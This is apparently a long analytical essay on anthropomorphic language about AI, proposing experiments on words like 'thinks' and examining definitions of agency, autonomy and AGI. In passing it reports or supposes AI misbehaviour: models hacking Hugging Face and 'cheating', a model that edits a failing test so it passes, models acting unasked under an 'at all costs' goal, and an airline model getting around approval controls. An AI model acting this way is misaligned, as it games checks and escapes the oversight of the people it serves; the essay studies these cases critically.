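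Besides human-like language, a trace includes calculations, which may help a reader notice a mistake, and its length alone may impress people. To measure the effect of the human-like style, researchers would have to show people the same calculations with and without phrases like "hmm" and "let me think." Palod and colleagues varied the kind of explanation people saw, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the style from that of the content.

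### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments changes only the word "reasoning" or "thinking". They also don't test professional forecasters, government officials or investors, and the more serious criticism of these words is mainly about people who, like them, have to judge what AI will do. Such people may be harder to mislead than the public because they look at test results and talk to developers, or easier because they hear the words every day and many work with people who use them. Mao and colleagues found that participants who knew more about AI responded more strongly when the assistant displayed several functions. This finding was exploratory, but it gives no reason to assume that knowledge protects people from such cues.

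All the experiments on descriptions were also brief. Hou and colleagues point out that an effect too small to see after half an hour might build up over years, or matter because so many people are exposed to it. This is a possible but unconfirmed hypothesis, and anyone who relies on it should say what evidence would count against it. Changes in how people talk about AI won't be enough to show that their beliefs have changed. Mao and colleagues mention a study in which training changed the language people used about AI but not how human they said it seemed or how much they trusted it.

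A more basic problem is that most of the questions about descriptions had no right answer. If the human-like articles had made people more afraid of losing control of AI, we would know that the wording changed their minds, but not that it misled them, because the readers of the plainer version might have been the ones who were wrong. To find out whether a word misleads people, we have to ask them for predictions that we can check.

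### An experiment on the words themselves

A better experiment would give every participant the same description of a real but unnamed model, including what it has solved, where it has failed, and which tools and permissions it has. One group would also read that it is "a reasoning model that thinks before it answers", another that it "writes intermediate text before it answers", and a third nothing about how it works. Every other word would stay the same, including "AI".

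Participants would then make three sets of forecasts. For capability, they would see ten new problems and estimate how many the model had solved, which the researchers would already know. Suppose it solved six. If people who read "thinks" expect eight on average and people who read "writes intermediate text" expect six, the word "thinks" has misled its readers. If the averages are instead six and three, the plainer wording is more misleading.

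For autonomy, participants would estimate how long the model can work on a task before a person has to step in, and how often it does something nobody asked for. Researchers can measure both in trial runs. This would test whether people infer from "it thinks" that "it has aims of its own", because a word could make them expect more initiative than the model shows without changing their estimates of its capability.

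For impact, they would forecast a figure that official statistics will later record, such as employment in a particular occupation in three years' time. They would then repeat the forecast, assuming that AI systems still need a person's approval for every step. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much of the expected impact depends on autonomy. If the difference is larger among people who read "thinks", the word has led them to tie AI's impact more closely to human-like agents, as the critics say it does.

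Studies need more people to detect smaller effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 390 people in each group. For a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need about 1,570. They could recruit that many members of the public through Prolific, but they could not realistically recruit that many central bankers. A study of experts could instead have each person judge several models, with a randomly chosen description for each model. Researchers could then compare each expert's judgments under different descriptions, which would require fewer experts. However, an expert who sees both descriptions may guess what the study is about.

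A longer version would address the objection about repeated exposure. For six months, half of a chatbot's users would see the word "Thinking" above the trace and the other half would see "Intermediate text". Both groups would answer the same forecasting questions at the beginning and the end. A developer could do this by changing one label. Outside researchers could probably do it with a browser extension, which Mao and colleagues used to add their assistant to the Reddit page.

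## Would other words describe the systems better?

Several critics have proposed replacements for the human terms people use about AI. Some would change only a word or two, while others would rewrite almost any sentence that describes a computer system as doing something.

### Describing what people use a system for

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) want writers to describe a system by what people build it or use it to do. They replace "speech recognition" with "automatic transcription" and "image recognition" with "image labeling". They also make people the subject of the sentence, so "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT".

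Their categories come from a paper they wrote with Peter Zukerman for the journal *First Monday*. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, lists the four risks that the paper attributes to describing systems in human terms. People may rely on a system for tasks it wasn't designed for. They may assume that a system that writes well also gives good health advice. They may not know who is to blame when the advice is bad. Some groups may also suffer more than others.

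Some of the replacements are improvements. Someone who reads "automatic transcription" knows what the product will give her, and she loses nothing when "recognition" is dropped. Other replacements lose information. "Hallucination", the usual word for a false answer that a model states confidently, becomes "undesirable output", which could also mean a rude answer. "False output" would be better because the reader would still learn that the answer was false.

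Bender and Inie would also say what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", because "good at" suggests that it has skills. They prefer to talk about functions that serve people's purposes rather than "capabilities". This makes it hard to describe an ability that nobody wanted. If a model sold for writing software can also break into a bank's computers, the bank needs to know that the model is good at this.

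They admit that some of their phrases are clunky, but think it is useful for writers to stop and consider what the technology does. For "AI agent" they suggest "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because the acronym, PUSM, sounds disgusting, so this name is also meant to influence readers.

### Intermediate tokens

Kambhampati's group asks for a smaller change. The full title of its position paper, according to Quanta Magazine, is "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!" A writer who uses the phrase "intermediate tokens" claims only that the model produced some text before its answer, which nobody disputes. Kambhampati told the magazine that "a fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory". Pradeep Dasigi, who helped train reasoning models at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, worries that researchers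 may be missing opportunities. If they assume a trace has to read like a person's thoughts, they may not look for text that reads worse but produces better answers.

But when Kambhampati explains what the tokens do, he compares them to what a person mumbles to jog her memory. This is also a human comparison, but it helps because it suggests that the exact words may hardly matter. It is unlikely to mislead, since he says which part of it he means. Even "trace" isn't neutral, because it suggests that the text is a record left by some process.

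### Glosslighting

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes a practice it calls "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker uses a familiar word that also has a narrow technical meaning. The audience understands the word in its familiar sense, but the speaker can claim to have meant the technical one when someone objects.

One of their examples is "agent". Google describes AI agents as software systems that "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users" and show reasoning and planning. This description suggests a system with initiative. If challenged, a developer can reply that an agent is only a model that a scaffold runs repeatedly until it reaches a stopping condition. LaCroix and colleagues similarly complain that the title of Wei and colleagues' paper leaves out the paper's caveat about reasoning.

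Their criticism applies even to speakers who don't mean to deceive, because the misunderstanding is foreseeable and universities, companies and the media reward the language that causes it. They also argue that scare quotes and footnotes don't remove a writer's responsibility, because non-experts are virtually certain to take the words in the human sense. That last claim is less certain than they suggest, since experiments on readers have so far found little sign that such wording changes what people believe.

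In an appendix, LaCroix and colleagues offer literal descriptions to use instead. They describe an "agent" as a model in a control loop with memory, tools and a policy for selecting tasks, which is accurate and easy to check. But "reasoning" becomes "multi-step pattern completion" and "knowledge" becomes "statistical association or memorised text". These are theories of how models work, and researchers disagree about the first. The appendix also defines hallucination as output that diverges from the training distribution (the patterns in the training text), whereas earlier in the paper they write that a made-up citation is a likely sequence given those patterns. The earlier account is better, because a made-up citation fools people by looking like the real ones in the training text. Fewer readers will notice a mistake like the appendix's when it is written in technical language.

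Dismissive phrases cause similar trouble. Internazionale's *Un pappagallo dopato che si specchia* (2026) discusses "stochastic parrot", the name Bender and her co-authors gave language models in 2021. According to the article, people now call a model "just a stochastic parrot" or "just statistics" to end a discussion they should be starting.

### Who cheated, and who apologised

Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, objects especially to the word "cheating". In his New York Times essay *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, Weatherby (2026) worries about the language that researchers and companies used after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. He doesn't mind saying "you" to a chatbot, just as he doesn't mind saying that his dog loves him.

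His essay also appeared in Spanish, as La Nación's *Dejemos de hablar de la IA como si fuera humana*. He argues that when a model has to solve a mathematics problem, the difference between doing the algebra and looking for the answer sheet means something only to people. If we say that the model cheated, we imply that it has escaped human control, and the people who trained and instructed it can avoid responsibility. He adds that such words don't help us predict what models will do.

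Weatherby is right that "cheating" can move the blame from a company to its product. His point about prediction is weaker. If one model does the algebra and another finds the answer sheet, they get the same score today, but someone who hears that the second model cheated can predict that their scores will probably be very different on a test with no answer sheet. His opening example also involves a prediction, since Anthropic's researchers believed that models that learned to cheat in one area would behave badly in others. He prefers to say that a model follows a stock story from its training text, such as one about a character who turns evil, but this would lead us to expect much the same behaviour.

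A case from January 2026 shows more clearly how wording can hide responsibility. People had been using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and underage girls. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) quotes Newsweek's headline, "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". xAI had not apologised. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and Grok had produced one, including a claim that xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters apparently took this post for a company statement, and other outlets adapted its story. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, the reply was "legacy media lies".

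Readers told that Grok had apologised would not have known that a user had ordered the apology, or that the people who could fix the system had promised nothing. Making the company the subject wouldn't have been enough to fix this. The Guardian's subheading "xAI says it is working to improve systems after lapses in safeguards" did this and was also false. The reporters first needed to find out who had produced the text and why. They could then have written "xAI dismisses questions about sexualised images of children", which is short and makes the company answerable.

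Ball also describes a lawsuit in which the publishers Hachette and Cengage accuse Google of infringing copyright when it trained its Gemini models. Their lawyers wrote that Gemini "confirmed" that its training data included a novel by N. K. Jemisin. A person can confirm that she has read a book, but a model normally can't look up what its developers trained it on. If Gemini can quote the novel at length, the quotations may be good evidence that the novel was in its training data, but Gemini's "confirmation" doesn't strengthen that evidence.

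In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the privacy organisation EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that human terms also help large technology companies control the debate about regulation. They want people to make clear that these systems are products, which is sensible because a product has a maker who can be held responsible for it.

### The case for ordinary words

Ordinary words are shorter than a mechanical description of a model, and they may predict its behaviour better. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a museum is closed on Mondays and asks for help planning a trip. If she says that the chatbot "knows" this, she will expect it to schedule the museum for another day and to object if she later asks for Monday. The description "a statistical association between 'museum' and 'Monday'" would not lead her to expect either. Dennett's reason for treating a system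 as rational is that doing so helps predict its behaviour, and she can do this without believing that the chatbot has a mind. If the chatbot schedules the museum for Monday anyway, she learns that "knows" overstated what it could do with the information.

A word's technical meaning can also become separate from its everyday one. "Horsepower", for example, now means about 746 watts. "Computer" used to mean a person who did calculations, but nobody is now misled when it refers to a machine. *We named them after the humans they were replacing* (2026), a post quoting another writer on the word's history, dates that shift to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

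"Reasoning" may not separate from its human meaning as easily as "horsepower" separated from horses. Reasoning has no fixed measure as horsepower does, since a count of "thinking" tokens gives only the length of a text. A chatbot also invites comparison with a person by calling itself "I", whereas an engine does nothing to make people think of a horse. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, told Ball that human metaphors are normal for a car or a ship, but that we have to suppress them when something gets too close to being human. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, say that even people with advanced technical knowledge automatically attribute human traits to technology, and report that human terms have become more common in research on language models.

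A different name for the field might have prevented some of this confusion. Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) recalls that in 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks there would be many fewer myths if their name had been chosen. He may be right, but the name might have been too vague to convey what the field was trying to do.

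### Three sentences rewritten

Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a shop's software, and one of the tests expects three items at £4 each to cost £11. The model writes that the total should be £12 and changes the test. Someone might say, "The model reasoned that the test was flawed." In the language of Kambhampati's group, that sentence would become "Before its answer, the model produced tokens stating that the test was flawed."

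Replacing "reasoned" with "produced tokens" removes the suggestion that the written argument led the model to change the test. It also makes it more obvious that somebody should check the test. But it leaves out any connection between the text and the change. If changing £12 to £11 in the trace would make the model leave the test alone, then what it wrote affected what it did, and "reasoned" conveys that, at least in the functional sense.

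The sentence "The model decided to retry" could describe two different events. A developer may have written a rule that runs the model again after any error. In that case the sentence is false, because the model decided nothing, and an accurate version is "The developer's software ran the model again after an error." Or the model may have produced a command to repeat a step, and then one could write "The model output a command to retry, and the software carried it out."

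Both versions remove the suggestion that the model weighed its options, and an engineer could use either one to see where to look if the retry charged a customer twice. The second has more than twice as many words as the original but otherwise loses little. A version with a person as the subject would lose much more. "The user retried the payment with the model" is false if the user was asleep, and it hides the fact that nobody approved the second payment. Bender and Inie's rule works for students who use ChatGPT because the students are doing something.

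"The model thinks for longer on hard problems" could be written literally as "The model produces more tokens before its answer when a problem is hard." The literal version doesn't suggest that the model recognises difficulty and tries harder. It is also easier to check, and the Apple puzzles and the mazes without walls show that it isn't true in general.

But the literal version leaves out why anyone would want the extra tokens. "Thinks for longer" implies that they help, and up to a point they often do. A better sentence would be "On familiar kinds of problem, the model usually writes more when the solution takes more steps, and this often improves its answers."

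### Rules worth keeping

The most useful rule is to find out who or what acted before choosing the subject of the sentence. Following it would have prevented the false reports about Grok, and it lets writers distinguish a retry that a developer programmed from one that the model initiated. The sentence should name a person if one acted, but inventing a human subject when nobody did is as misleading as inventing a decision by a machine.

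Writers should also say that a model "wrote" the steps in its trace, and keep "reasoned" for cases where there is evidence that those steps affected the answer. They should replace vague comparisons such as "longer" with the measured quantity. These rules make sentences more accurate whether or not they change readers' beliefs about AI.

A general ban on words for thinking isn't justified, because it would remove useful predictions along with false suggestions, and some replacements only swap one disputed theory for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Shanahan's advice to step back from the conversation occasionally and remember how these systems work. A writer can explain once what "reasoning" refers to and then use the word alone. LaCroix and colleagues would reply that people forget such explanations, as many forgot Wei and colleagues' caveat.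 The literal wording therefore belongs in the title or headline, which is all that many people read.

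## Does the ability to reason make a system an agent?

Someone who accepts that a language model reasons may also assume that it has aims and will act on them. Whether that follows depends on what an agent is, and the companies that build AI agents don't agree. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two of these companies. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes that the user doesn't have to do the work. Anthropic's definition requires the model to direct the process and choose its own tools. A program that renews someone's library books every month by a fixed rule is an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

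### Agency, autonomy and capability

Computer scientists often use "agent" broadly. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig applies it to anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Philosophers usually require an agent to act intentionally, with beliefs and desires that explain what it does. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that nobody has shown AI systems to have these mental states, so they may not be agents in the philosophers' sense. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an agent to have such mental states. They say a robot can find its way around a room and carry out complex tasks there without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

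We can define agency as the pursuit of goals through action, a position between the textbook's and the philosophers'. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Capability is what it can do when someone asks, regardless of what it is permitted to do.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, show how a system can have little agency but a lot of autonomy, or the reverse. A system that can use only a calculator has little agency because it can do very little, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day and processes large numbers of sums unsupervised. Another system may have many tools but keep asking the user for feedback, which gives it more agency and less autonomy. Neither description indicates how well the system does its work.

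### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, including autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy runs from a system that acts only as a person dictates to one that needs no oversight. Goal complexity is higher for systems that can break a goal into more subgoals and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle.

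Efficacy, the power to change things, depends on how large a system's effects are and where they occur. Their grid of efficacy scores amounts to a sum. A system gets one, two or three points for the size of its effects, plus zero if it acts only in a simulation, one if people have to carry out what it suggests, or two if it acts on the physical world directly. A system that can only observe scores 0.

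| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, chooses its moves without help but can't affect anything outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 affects the world only through what people do with its answers. Claude can also operate a browser and other software. A Waymo car drives itself through traffic and may ask for human help in unusual situations, but it can only drive. These are judgments rather than measurements, but they show that a system can be extraordinarily good at something, as AlphaGo is at Go, and still score low on most dimensions of agency.

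The scores are less useful for finding out whether reasoning leads to agency, because they partly depend on reasoning ability. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for goal complexity because it responds sensibly to complicated requests, and Claude gets 4 partly because it reasons better. A model that answers hard questions well therefore scores higher on a dimension of agency even if it isn't pursuing anything. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) similarly counts long-term planning and acting for reasons as parts of agency.

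*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) tries to define agency without including intelligence. Its three dimensions of agency are how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first approach fails. By this standard, a less intelligent system that keeps trying has more agency than a highly intelligent one that stops at every obstacle to ask for instructions.

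### One model at five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by what the user still has to do. They imagine one model with a fixed set of tools on an ordinary computer. A user asks it to help her understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out. The model could handle this request at any of five levels of autonomy.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
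|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The model suggests search terms, summarises reports when she asks and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The model drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the tasks, and she can take over any of the model's. |
| 3 | Consultant | The model does the work but asks her which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. She can comment but not take over. |
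| 4 | Approver | The model works alone until it needs a password, or her approval for something like the format of the report. |
| 5 | Observer | The model delivers a finished report. She can read its activity log and switch it off, but can't give it any instructions along the way. |

The model reasons equally well at every level. At level 1 it could have planned the research, but its developers designed it to leave the planning to the user. How well a model reasons therefore doesn't determine how much autonomy it has.

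Autonomy and capability are harder to separate when we try to measure them. Feng and colleagues propose having a system attempt a set of tasks alone, then giving it more and more help until it reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of help it needs determines its autonomy level. But a system might fail without help because it isn't capable enough, or because its developers built it to wait for approval. A tester would have to look at why it stopped to tell which.

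### Affordances, goals and intelligence

LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats reasoning as only one part of agency. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is an agent to the extent that it has all three, so one that reasons superbly but has no way to act, or no preference about what happens, is not much of an agent. LawZero is trying to build such a non-agentic reasoner.

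Their test for a preference is easiest to see in a classifier, a program that sorts cases into types. Suppose that 40% of scans with a certain appearance show a tumour. A classifier trained only to fit the data gives such a scan a 40% probability of showing a tumour. If its developers give tumours double weight in training, the probability becomes (2 × 0.4) ÷ (2 × 0.4 + 0.6), or about 57%. Fornasiere and colleagues would say that the second classifier has a preference, because the extra weight reflects a choice and not the evidence. But this bias doesn't amount to pursuing a goal, because the classifier does nothing to make tumours more common or to get doctors to agree with it.

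*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a system can't keep pursuing a goal without some lasting record of what it has chosen to value. In a system built on a language model, that record could be a line in the scaffold's memory, which people can read and delete, or a tendency in the model's parameters, which is much harder to find.

### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks that a system can be an agent without being intelligent. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that language models don't think, reason or understand, but that they act successfully and can learn to act better. He contrasts them with a wave in the sea, which affects things but can't learn to affect them differently or better. In his view, reinforcement learning gave ChatGPT this ability to improve, and people have never before had to deal with an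 agent that learns in this way without being intelligent.

Floridi claims that effective action doesn't require intelligence, and many simple machines show this. He also claims that language models have no intelligence, but the evidence for this is weaker. He relied partly on mistakes such as ChatGPT's failure to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so such mistakes are no longer good evidence, though he could still say that the models don't understand their proofs. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* takes almost the opposite view. It rejects the claim that the models have no intelligence and questions whether they are agents.

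In 2004 Floridi and Sanders proposed that an artificial agent must interact with its environment, operate without direct external control, and adapt. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that these criteria don't mention goals. *From AI to Octopi and Back* objects that an octopus's tentacles meet all three criteria but aren't agents. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later lecture, Floridi would rather ask what kind of agents AI systems are than whether they really think.

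### Agency as a social relation

All these accounts treat agency as something a system has. Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, so a model can't have more or less of it. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

Timaite and Castelle base their view on the work of the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, who describe agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability depends on other people, who praise or blame the agent, recognise its right to do certain things, hold it to its duties, and expect it to give reasons. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from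 AI research in the 1990s and found that only one included any part of accountability. They say that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept such definitions uncritically. Like Weatherby, they warn that companies can shift blame to their models by describing them as agents.

Suppose a shop's program refunds the wrong customer. The program is flexible, since it worked out whom to pay and how. But the shop has to answer for the mistake, because nobody expects the program to. If customers and courts began to blame the program, its social status would change without any change to its code. Timaite and Castelle are right that measuring the program could not reveal that status.

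They go too far in calling the idea of increasing agency nonsensical. The number of refunds the program makes before anyone checks, and the amount of money it can move, don't depend on whether anyone considers it an agent. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Feng and colleagues' levels, which already describe a relation between a system and its user. It is safer to say that a program has more autonomy, and to state what it does unsupervised, than to say it has more agency.

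### Four simpler systems

A system can reason and still be an agent only in a very thin sense. A theorem prover with no tools searches until it has derived a given statement or run out of time, which counts as reasoning on the functional account. Someone could call the statement its goal and each step an action, just as AlphaGo acts within a game. But the search can't affect anything outside the program, and once it ends, the prover does nothing until someone enters another statement.

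AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, doesn't search for ways to bring anything about. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, say that people don't usually consider such systems agents, because they take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. AlphaFold shows that a system can be highly capable without being an agent, whether or not we call what it does reasoning.

A thermostat acts without reasoning. It senses the temperature and turns on the heating, so it meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), in its account of Floridi's philosophy, places the thermostat at the low end of a scale because it reacts without deliberating. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that we can describe any system with outputs as having a goal. A thermostat's goal could be to keep the room at 20 degrees, and even a rock's could be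 to roll downhill. One way to exclude such cases is Dennett's test of whether the description is useful. Saying that the thermostat wants the room to be 20 degrees adds hardly anything to saying that it turns on the heating below 20 degrees. Chai and Railton say much the same of motion-detecting light switches, but are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner a limited kind of agent, since it learns a map of the room and adjusts its behaviour to the dust.

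A simple trading program can do much more damage than a thermostat. Suppose the program buys a share when the share's average price over the last 10 days rises above its average over the last 50, and sells when the 10-day average falls below the 50-day one. It doesn't plan or weigh evidence. If it can trade from a bank's account without approval, it has a great deal of autonomy and could lose millions overnight. A language model that only writes reports about shares may reason far better, but it can't place orders.

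### From planning to action

These cases show that reasoning and agency can exist separately, but reasoning may still tend to lead to agency. Planning is a kind of reasoning, because it means working out which actions would bring about a result. If a model plans well, it needs only a scaffold that carries out its plans to form a system that acts. Developers also train models on long tasks and reward them for finishing, which favours models that persist when they meet obstacles. On this argument, a good enough reasoner is nearly an agent, and ordinary training is enough to make it one.

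Another reason to expect reasoning and agency to develop together, according to Chai and Railton, is that systems can learn by acting. A system that acts can compare its predictions with the results. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. If systems learn to solve problems by acting, the best reasoners may be those that learned this way. But AlphaZero acted only within games. A developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulation, then deploy it without the power to act.

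Planning is a kind of reasoning, but a planner doesn't have to share the goal of its plan. A travel agent can plan a customer's trip to Peru without wanting to go. A model's ability to plan a fundraising campaign for either side in an election shows that it can work towards a stated goal, but not that it favours either side. Much reasoning, such as proving that there is no largest prime number, also involves no planning.

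A planner can also act when it is placed in a scaffold, which can be very simple. The scaffold carries out each command that the model writes and adds the result to the model's input, until the model writes that it has finished. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls this "explicit agency" because the loop that keeps the system going is visible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to make such systems more autonomous, since a system that reasons better can get around some obstacles without guidance. But the agent is the model and the loop together, and somebody chose to build the loop. People still set most of the final goals, as Chai and Railton note, while the system chooses the subgoals. This leaves the system some freedom, because it may choose a subgoal that the user would have forbidden.

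The claim about training is the most important and the least certain. The chances of getting past each obstacle in a task multiply, like those of getting each move right in the Tower of Hanoi. If repairing a piece of software involves ten obstacles, a model that gets past each one half the time will finish about one attempt in a thousand, and one that gets past each 90% of the time will finish about 35% of its attempts. Rewarding a model for finishing therefore strongly reinforces whatever makes it keep trying.

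LawZero thinks that training gives language models "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. In its account, a model first learns to imitate people who write in pursuit of their goals, and reinforcement learning then trains it to behave more like such a person. Fornasiere and colleagues, also at LawZero, say that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed. These claims seem to conflict, but they can both be right if such a model can continue a swindler's letter as readily as an honest person's, without preferring either.

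However, developers reward the model for finishing tasks they set, in the situations that arise in training. It doesn't follow that the model will start a task nobody gave it, or continue one after being told to stop. Developers can also reward a model for stopping to ask, which would make it more likely to ask. LawZero cites experiments and incidents in which models did things nobody wanted, but in one of the experiments the researchers had told the models to pursue their goal "at all costs". That experiment is better evidence of what the models can do under such an order than of what they would do without it.

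### Able, disposed and permitted

Suppose an airline connects a model to its booking system. The model is able to act as an agent if it can move a passenger to a later flight when told to, by finding a seat, making the new booking and cancelling the old one. It is disposed to act as one if it starts rebooking passengers without being asked, or looks for another way to make a change the system has refused. It is permitted to act as one if the software carries out the model's commands without waiting for staff approval.

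The chance that the model changes a particular booking unasked is

P(unasked change) = P(it tries) × P(the software lets it | it tries) × P(it succeeds | it tries and the software lets it)

If the model tries to make an unrequested change in 1% of cases, the software allows half of those attempts, and 80% of the allowed attempts succeed, the chance of such a change is 0.4%. A model that reasoned perfectly might succeed in every allowed attempt, which would raise the chance to 0.5%. If that model also tried in 10% of cases, the chance would be 5%. If staff had to approve every change and always refused unrequested ones, the chance would be zero, provided that the model couldn't get around them.

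Tests of reasoning are mainly evidence about whether the model would succeed if it tried to change bookings without being told to. They may also be evidence about whether the software would stop it, because a better reasoner may be better at finding a way around the controls. They provide very little evidence about how often it would try. To find that out, the airline would have to run the model on a copy of the booking system, where it could change bookings but was not told to, and count how often it did.

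## Is human-like agency a sound threshold for judging AI's impact?

People who forecast AI's effects often start by asking when AI will be able to do whatever a person can do, and they expect the large effects to come after that. This ability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some of the best-known definitions of AGI require a system to act on its own as well as be good at many things. A forecaster who expects large effects only after AGI, and adopts one of these definitions, has assumed that those effects require autonomy before looking at any evidence.

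### How autonomy entered the definition

In *agi (disambiguation)*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, popularised the term "AGI" in the early 2000s. Most AI programs at the time could do only one thing, such as play backgammon, and Goertzel wanted a title for a book about more ambitious systems. His definition required a system to solve many kinds of problem, learn to solve new ones, and have some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, quotes another definition, in which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin describe a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Such a program would be a person in software form, and a test of problem-solving could not show that anyone had built one.

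OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that such a system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do the work without a person directing every action. A system that prepared better contracts, tax returns and diagnoses than any professional, but stopped for approval at every step, would meet only the first condition. It would not be AGI under the charter, even though it would affect the work of lawyers, accountants and doctors.

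Other definitions don't require autonomy. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines could do acceptably. A 2024 Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI explicitly says that AGI doesn't require autonomy. Holden Karnofsky, who directed grants for research on AI risk, prefers the term "transformative AI", which he uses for any AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, even if it lacks many human abilities.

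### A date to count from

OpenAI's deal with Microsoft required it to share revenue until it reached AGI. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, the companies' 2023 contract reportedly defined AGI as systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is a poor test of intelligence, since Apple earned nearly that much in 2024, mostly from phone sales. In April 2026 the two companies amended the deal, so the payments now run through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves.

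When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The Hornet's *Special Edition*.

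Toner says people often use the term "AGI" to predict a sudden change, expecting life to go on much as it does now until AGI arrives and to be very different afterwards. Two people who think this way but disagree about whether Astra is AGI will also disagree about whether the change has begun, even if they agree about everything the model can do. Astra's results are uneven enough to support either view. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software around it, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate workflows with many steps.

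### Reasons to expect a threshold

An accountant whose software prepares 90% of each tax return can serve more clients, and they still need her for the rest. Once the software prepares the whole return, clients can compare its price with her fee and drop her. Her position therefore changes more when the software takes over the last 10% than when it took over any earlier part.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes an argument that such changes will also be sudden. To replace a driver, a car has to be good enough at every part of driving. By the time it can handle the hardest part, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would improve sharply when self-driving cars became common. AI Impacts is not persuaded, because a new technology can usually help people before it replaces them. A car that warned its driver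 about bicycles would provide much of the safety improvement before self-driving cars arrived. Machines and processes have often been replaced by new kinds, yet AI Impacts found few cases in which a single advance equalled more than ten years of earlier progress.

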